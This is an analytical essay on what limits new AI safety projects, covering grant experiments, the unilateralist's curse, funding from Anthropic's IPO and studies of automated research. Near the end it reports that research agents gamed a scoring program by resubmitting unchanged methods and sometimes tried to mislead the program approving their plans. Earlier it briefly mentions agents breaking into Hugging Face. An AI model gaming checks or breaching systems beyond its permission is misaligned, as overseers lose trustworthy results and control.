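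The best experimental evidence on displacement comes from ordinary businesses. *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (McKenzie 2017) studied a national business-plan competition in Nigeria. Almost 24,000 people applied in 2011 to start or expand a firm. The organisers invited the best 6,000 to four days of training and scored their detailed plans. The highest scorers won automatically. McKenzie picked 729 more winners at random from 1,841 other semifinalists, which left 1,112 similar applicants for comparison. Winners received about $50,000 each in four instalments, and had to meet modest targets for sales and hiring to get the later ones.

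| | Without the grant | Effect of winning |
|---|---|---|
| New applicants running a firm after three years | 54% | +37 points |
| New applicants with at least ten workers after three years | 11% | +23 points |
| Existing firms still operating after three years | 76% | +20 points |
| New applicants running a firm after five years | 53% | +24 points |
| Existing firms still operating after five years | 76% | +10 points |

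The effects were smaller in the five-year survey, possibly because it took place in a severe recession. The additional firms spanned the same range of productivity as the firms that people started without a grant. Winners had no more mentors or business contacts than losers, and McKenzie concludes that the grants worked mainly by letting people buy equipment and hire workers.

More than half of the new applicants who did not win a grant were running a firm three years later, compared with about 91 percent of winners. The grant was therefore responsible for roughly four in ten of the winners' firms. An incubator that counts every organisation its participants found would also overstate its effect, because they would have founded some of them without its help.

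The survey also gives a rough measure of displacement. Winning made new applicants 37 percentage points more likely to run a firm, but only 12 points more likely to be in work. So about two thirds of the additional owners would have had another job if they had not won. Hiring employees displaced less work, since only 36 percent of the most recently hired workers had come from another job, and the rest had been unemployed or studying. McKenzie could not measure how much business the winners took from competitors, although the winners were no more likely than the losers to have cut their prices.

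The Nigerian results are strong evidence that money can cause more starts when many able applicants lack it. They apply best to founders who have passed a serious selection but cannot raise a first grant, like some of Catalyze's founders. They are much weaker evidence on whether those founders' projects would be worth starting. The Nigerian firms mostly hired people without jobs, whereas a new AI safety laboratory recruits from the few experienced researchers whom existing laboratories also want. The firms also needed customers, so any that sold nothing would soon have closed.

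Established scientists are harder to move. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change topic, using data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Myers explains in LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) that the NIH sometimes sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject, such as childhood brain tumours or treatments for opioid abuse. He compared the subject of each funding call with applicants' earlier work, using data that the American Council on Science and Health says ran from 2002 to 2009. His model also allowed for scientists being less likely to apply when many others will.

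Myers found that to change a scientist's direction by one standard deviation, which he calls qualitatively small, a funder has to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year (working paper abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, 2018). Targeted calls may still be worthwhile. The working paper found that their costs and benefits were about the same as those of grants on topics that scientists choose themselves. The published version concludes that targeted calls attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

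The dollar figure probably does not apply to existential-risk research. Medical scientists have laboratories, equipment and years of knowledge tied to their topic, while many people who enter AI safety are early in their careers and already want to work on it. The study is most relevant to plans to bring in senior outsiders, such as biologists who would have to give up successful research to study defences against engineered pandemics. They may turn down an ordinary grant even if they think the project is sound. Funders could spend less by looking for scientists whose current work is already close to the topic that needs research.

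Funding a project also uses money that could support something else. Measuring that loss requires knowing what the next-best grant would achieve, and estimates of this vary enormously. NunoSempere estimated that reducing existential risk by a hundredth of a percentage point through technical AI safety research would cost between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion. An assessor can more easily name the grant that would lose out and ask whether the project is clearly better or clearly worse, which is one of the checks NunoSempere recommends.

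### Projects that do harm

A project can also make the world worse. If each of the ten projects in the opening example also had a 5 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the total expected harm would be 50 units, and the gain of 38 would become a loss of 12.

Kidd doubts that most start-ups in the field could do that much damage, but he makes exceptions for a new company at the frontier of AI development and for a toxic advocacy group. Other people see risks in ordinary field-building. One commenter on his post had spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping with recruitment workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI alignment group. The commenter's clearest effect on anyone was that a participant who had shown little interest in AI safety left a job in another field to work at OpenAI on making AI more capable. The commenter still guessed that the workshops did more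 good than harm.

Kidd estimates that about 2 percent of MATS alumni work on AI capabilities at leading companies, while about 80 percent work on safety. The average alum working on capabilities would therefore have to do about 40 times as much harm as the average alum working on safety does good before the harm outweighed the good. But about 22 percent of all alumni do safety work for for-profit employers, including AI companies, and people disagree about whether safety work at AI companies helps. Kidd accepts that some employers that seem respectable today may seem less so later, as OpenAI now does to many people in the field.

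Even well-informed people often disagree about whether a project is good or bad. Kidd named seven organisations he was particularly excited about, all launched with help from the incubator Halcyon Futures. Habryka was excited about two of them, quite negative about one, and neutral or confused about the rest. A commenter thought that selling safety-related training tasks to AI companies does more good than harm, while Habryka suspected the opposite. When people disagree in this way, the most optimistic person usually decides whether the project starts.

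Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this leads to too many harmful projects. Suppose several groups could each start a project, and each acts only for the common good. A group's estimate of the project's value is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low. If the project is in fact harmful and each of N groups has a probability p of wrongly judging it good, the probability that at least one group starts it is

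P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten groups each have a 5 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one wrongly starts the project is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. With twenty groups it is 64 percent. This can happen even if nobody is selfish, reckless or biased, because the project starts if one group misjudges it, even when the other nine judge correctly and hold back. The calculation assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If they all trust the same adviser, they tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance is closer to 5 percent.

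Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The groups can share their evidence and reasoning, unless the information is itself dangerous, hold a vote, or follow an existing law or professional rule. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause lasted until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines. It prevented any one laboratory from deciding for everyone, but it also delayed useful experiments along with dangerous ones.

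Groups that cannot communicate can each require a margin of safety before starting a project. In one version of the paper's model, where errors are typically as large as the differences between projects, each of four groups should act only if its estimate is more than one standard deviation above zero. Compared with acting on any positive estimate, this cuts the chance that someone starts a project whose true value is one standard deviation below zero from about 50 percent to 9 percent. It also cuts the chance for a mildly good project, half a standard deviation above zero, from 99 percent to 77 percent.

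How many good projects are lost depends on the rule. The next table gives the chance that a project starts when ten groups judge it independently.

| Rule | Harmful project that each group has a 5% chance of favouring | Good project that each has a 60% chance of favouring | Unfamiliar good project that each has a 10% chance of favouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group is enough | 40% | Over 99% | 65% |
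| Two groups must favour it | 9% | Over 99% | 26% |
| Six groups must favour it | Almost 0 | 63% | Almost 0 |

Requiring a single second opinion stops most harmful projects and blocks almost none of the good ones that people can easily recognise. A majority vote prevents nearly all the harm, but also blocks more than a third of those good projects. Either rule is likely to block a good idea that most people wrongly dislike. The model has no such ideas because it assumes people are as likely to overrate a project as to underrate it, but a field whose members share the same training and funders could easily be biased against something unfamiliar.

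Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what we regard as progress came from people who ignored the majority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their work, uses this admission to support the conclusion in its title. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that earlier societies discouraged independent thinking so strongly that some excess did good. Modern science rewards originality, so the excess may now do more harm. Neither side has counted the cases, and a fair count would have to include harmful projects that people considered and quietly dropped.

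The argument applies more strongly to some projects than to others. A study that turns out to be useless wastes money, but other people can ignore it. A paper that explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous cannot be taken back once it is published, and a careless campaign can turn officials against a whole subject. Second opinions are most valuable for projects that could do this kind of harm, and for most others they would mainly cause delay.

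Funders already provide a check on harmful projects, since most founders cannot go far without money. But when many funders decide separately, a harmful project can go ahead if just one of them is too optimistic. The old objection to sharing rejected applications therefore has some force, especially when the second funder does not know why the first one refused. If programmes shared their reasons along with the applications, a new funder could back a project that others had merely found weak, and seek a second opinion when someone had warned that a project might do lasting harm.

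## How lead times, new money and automated research move the constraint

Most new projects need a year or more before they produce anything useful, and by then the field may be short of something else. In 2023 funders approved good proposals and then lacked the money to pay for them. By 2026 the largest funder had more money than its staff could give away. Someone who starts a project now therefore has to guess what will be scarce in 2028 or 2029, when the project will do most of its work. That is unusually hard now because Anthropic's founders and staff have promised to give away very large sums and AI systems have begun to do some kinds of research cheaply.

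### How long projects take to mature

Few projects have published enough dates to show how long they took. Four that have are:

| Project | First step | Later step | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities' university programme | April 2023: the team begins looking for ideas | January 2024: founders due to start | 9 months |
| Catalyze Impact | November 2024: the pilot begins | March 2026: most of its organisations have raised six or seven figures | 16 months |
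| Timaeus | August 2023: first grant | 2026: part of Resolution, which receives $160 million | About 3 years |
| MATS | November 2021: first grants, for five participants | 2025: about 100 participants per programme | Almost 4 years |

The last three are successes, so a typical project may take longer or never get that far. The later steps show only that an organisation had become able to do or support research on a larger scale, not that the research had produced results.

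Some needs arise too suddenly for anyone to found an organisation in response. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) points out that Coefficient Giving was already funding one of them, Redwood Research. A funder who waited for the break-in before paying for such expertise would have been years too late.

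A delay can change the diagnosis of what limits starts. In an invented example where the scarcest input again sets the number of starts, a training programme takes two years to prepare five more founders.

| | Ideas | Founders | Assessments | Money for | Starts | Starts with five more founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 40 | 15 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Year 3 | 40 | 15 | 25 | 60 | 15 | 20 |

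In year 1 money is the binding constraint, and nobody could pay more founders. But a training programme that begins that year delivers its founders in year 3, when they allow five more projects to start. A funder who waits until founders are visibly scarce will not have them until year 5. If the money never comes, the programme will have wasted its budget and two years of five people's time, so the decision to begin it in year 1 depends on a forecast of funding in year 3.

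### The funding cycle since 2022

Funding has been hard to forecast. Money for new programmes was plentiful in the summer of 2022 but became scarce when FTX collapsed that November. In 2023 Snodin cited the shortage as a reason to value new projects less, since adding projects makes more sense for the field when money is plentiful. Approved proposals were already waiting for money, so a new project that won a grant would probably have taken it from one of them.

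That argument applies to the money a project needs in its first months. The larger grants come later, and Snodin expected funding for AI-risk projects to improve significantly in roughly one to two years (late 2024 to late 2025). He thought it could be very useful to be ready to launch organisations then, and he advised people considering running an incubator to spend some of the meantime founding something themselves.

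The forecast was broadly right. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding doubled between 2024 and 2025, and they are on course to roughly triple in 2026. Snodin also expected better conditions for incubation, but these improved more slowly. Catalyze and the founders it trained still struggled to raise money around the time of its pilot, and Coefficient Giving did not launch its own programme for founders until September 2026, almost three years after Snodin wrote.

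The amount of funding available when a project starts can be a poor guide to how much will be available when it needs its next grant. A project that began in mid-2022, when money was plentiful, had to look for its second grant when funding was scarce. One that began in January 2024 had little money available at first, but if it survived its first year, it could apply for larger grants as funding recovered.

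### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a share sale, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold them at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may still have to issue. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that they closed at $97.17 on the first day and at $87.64 on 23 November.

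Nearly all the promised donations consist of shares, so their value changes daily.

| Source | Estimated value | When it could reach charities |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a company that Anthropic owns | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable yet |
| Shares that staff have pledged | $23 billion at about $95 a share | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for the staff pledges | $53 billion at about $95 a share | No date given |
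| The seven founders' pledge of 80 percent of their shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The first three are together worth about $144 billion at the 23 November price. About half of the staff take part in the donation programme, in which Anthropic matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. The founders' promise is the least firm, because Anthropic describes it in its filing as a set of "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

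In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion. By October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) put it at nearly $80 billion, based on the latest private share price. Its value could also fall quickly.

Nobody has said how much of the $144 billion will go to existential risk. If one percent did, spread over ten years, it would add about $144 million a year, less than a tenth of what Manifund expects funders to spend on AI safety in 2026. Ten percent would add $1.4 billion a year, more than three quarters of that expected spending. The percentage that goes to existential risk therefore matters far more to the field than daily changes in the share price.

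Anthropic's gifts so far are a weak guide to what its employees will fund, because the employees may have other priorities. Canelakes lists $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places young workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area. Another $40 million went to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. None of these gifts is a grant for existential-risk research. But Transformer reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco early in 2026, more than twice as many as from four other leading AI developers combined.

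Other AI companies could add to the total. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to bring American philanthropy about $40 billion a year for all causes. According to Stan, that projection assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares, and Anthropic has now done so.

### Giving and starting before the money arrives

In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who directs the detection work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argued for giving before the expected wave of donations arrives. As Transformer summarises his reasoning, someone who knows that a lot of money will reach their favourite charities next year can do more good by giving now.

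The logic depends on diminishing returns. Suppose an organisation expects $500,000 from other donors this year and $5 million next year, and that each doubling of its budget adds the same amount of value. The value of a gift is then proportional to

log(1 + gift ÷ other funding)

A gift of $100,000 is worth log(1.2), or about 0.18, this year and log(1.02), or about 0.02, next year, so giving now does about nine times as much good. But funding might instead fall next year, as it did for many groups after FTX. If it fell to $250,000, the same $100,000, held until then, would be worth log(1.4), or about 0.34. Waiting would be better if the fall were slightly more likely than the rise.

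The same reasoning favours starting organisations early, because a donor with $10 million to give in 2028 will need an organisation to give it to. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, a group that matches donors with scientific projects, says in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that spending philanthropic money is hard and doesn't happen automatically once a donor has it. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, is already preparing. Its recipients need mobile phones, so this year it secured investment for a supply chain that can deliver many more of them. A research organisation could prepare by adding a second manager, testing its hiring process or scoping an agenda that it cannot yet afford.

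New organisations have less time than this suggests. The next table assumes that a search for a plan and founders starts in December 2026 and takes nine months, as Rethink Priorities' search did, and that a six-month pilot follows.

| Date | The new organisation | Anthropic's staff and founders |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | The search begins | Staff can sell up to a tenth of their shares |
| May 2027 | The search continues | Most staff can sell or give the rest by now |
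| September 2027 | Founders begin the pilot | Staff have been free to give for about four months |
| November 2027 | The pilot continues | The founders can sell or give all their shares by now |
| March 2028 | The pilot ends and the organisation seeks a larger grant | All can give |
| 2029 | First substantial research results | Unknown |

Canelakes and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) describe the limits on sales. On this schedule, a new organisation would miss the first donations from Anthropic staff but could be ready for a large grant soon after the company's founders are free to give. The earliest money will mostly go to existing organisations or to founders whom donors already trust.

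The money could easily arrive later than the table allows. Many employees will probably put shares into donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on. Donors who expect the shares to rise also have a financial reason to wait. When Anthropic let staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, buyers struggled to find willing sellers, according to Transformer. But employees who think dangerous AI may come soon have a reason to give quickly. Adam Nash, whose company Daffy runs donor-advised funds for Anthropic's staff, expects this generation to give faster than earlier ones, though he has a business interest in saying so.

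### Whose projects the money will suit

People who got rich from an AI company may prefer research that suits the company, even if they are sincere about safety. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders, has argued for work that helps companies reduce risks without slowing down. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, expects little of the money to reach groups such as PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. It expects much more to go to alignment research, model testing and practical policy frameworks.

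Money could therefore become plentiful for some projects and remain the binding constraint for others. Projects whose value depends on independence from AI companies are the most likely to stay short of funding, including the outside auditors and company scorecards on Coefficient Giving's list of gaps. METR, which tests advanced models, accepts no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. A new auditor with similar rules would have to turn down some of the new money, but without such rules people might not trust its findings. Money from other donors would be especially valuable to these projects.

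Even donors outside Anthropic often depend on the same industry. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic, and last year they moved their stake to a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it personally. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. A serious AI accident could therefore lower share prices and so shrink the budgets of the people best able to investigate it.

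The donors may not keep their promises. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give most of their wealth away. David Callahan, who edits *Inside Philanthropy*, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly or not at all at first, but he thinks Anthropic's founders will follow through eventually. Even if they do, the money may arrive too late for a new organisation.

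The comparison with FTX is only partly reassuring. Kaufman pointed out that even if the AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back gifts of shares that employees had earned legitimately. Grantees could rely on money they had received, but they would be no better protected than FTX's grantees were against losing money they were still expecting. A founder who starts now because of the expected donations needs a plan for getting through 2028 without them.

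### Two tests of automated research

A project that matures in 2028 will also have much better AI tools. Two studies from the summer of 2026 suggest which parts of research AI systems could already do. Both mainly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but their results differed greatly.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known faults in language models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to requests disguised to get around safety rules. For each fault, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt took about half an hour of training, and a separate program scored the result on three to five public tests. The agents could see and improve on one another's results for up to 48 hours.

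The best methods reduced all ten faults, and also worked on larger models and on an extra test that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours of work on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts. Two of the three researchers who ran the study worked at Anthropic, which has an interest in showing what its model can do.

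Even so, each agent cost only about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, or roughly $6 for each method they tried, not counting the specialised chips for training. The human researchers earned up to $1,200 for one idea.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when data differ from a model's training data. Neither question had a score to improve. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the AI model and extra money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

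The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves, which most of the team had not expected. Both papers still received clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with hypotheses much like the human authors' own, then dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours after small, weak tests. One had planned around 40 hours of exploration but stopped after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and kept the same design. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way when it was given one of the questions.

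Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The two studies also set different standards, since beating an untrained model is easier than getting into a leading conference. But because both used the same model, the contrast is good evidence that its success depends heavily on whether someone has already found a reliable way to score work on the problem.

### What cheap experiments leave scarce

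If agents can do most of the engineering, one researcher with a modest budget could attempt a project that used to need a team. Researchers would have fewer people to hire and less money to raise, so more projects would start. Whether this leads to more valuable research depends on how many good questions there are and how many people can check the answers.

Suppose a field has 20 good questions and enough expert time to check 15 results. While experiments are expensive, it can complete only 10 projects, all on good questions. Cheap agents then let it complete 50 projects, 20 on the good questions and 30 on poor ones.

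| | Results | Checked | Checked results on good questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive experiments | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cheap experiments, and checkers recognise the good questions | 50 | 15 | 15 |
| Cheap experiments, and checkers choose at random | 50 | 15 | 6 |

In the last row, the field finishes five times as many projects but gets fewer results it can use. People who can recognise a good question before the work begins, and people who can check results, are more valuable than they were when experiments were expensive. The employers MATS interviewed similarly expect people who open new lines of research to become more valuable as AI takes over experimental work.

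Automated research already needs checking. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and in some it tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. The monitoring caught the cheating, but the agents were not trying hard to hide it. Improvements from training against only one test also did not carry over to other situations, so someone had to find several good tests for each fault. The agents could not have worked on a danger that nobody has learned to measure.

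Agents may also speed up some kinds of safety work much more than others. Studying faults that appear only after an AI system has worked for days takes long, expensive experiments, and Chen and colleagues worry that this research will fall behind AI capabilities. An organisation that checks companies' claims also needs access, legal arrangements and a reputation, and faster experiments do little to provide these. A funder choosing what to start for 2029 might therefore prefer a group that designs tests for hard-to-measure dangers over another programme that teaches people to run standard experiments.

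Some evidence points the other way. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two sets did about equally well. If that held for choosing problems as well as methods, good questions would stop being scarce. Kirgis and colleagues found that AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But both papers under review were bad, so the study could not show whether the AI reviewers recognise quality or reject nearly everything.

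Better versions of these tests could settle much of this. Researchers could give AI reviewers strong and weak unpublished papers and see whether their verdicts match those of experts who do not know who wrote them. If they do, checking will take little expert time as well. Senior researchers could rank proposed questions without knowing which came from an AI, then track what the best of each kind lead to. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with newer models and more papers, and a clear acceptance or two would weaken the case that judgement stays scarce. If experiments become far cheaper and the number of new projects hardly changes, the cost of experiments was not what kept people from starting projects.
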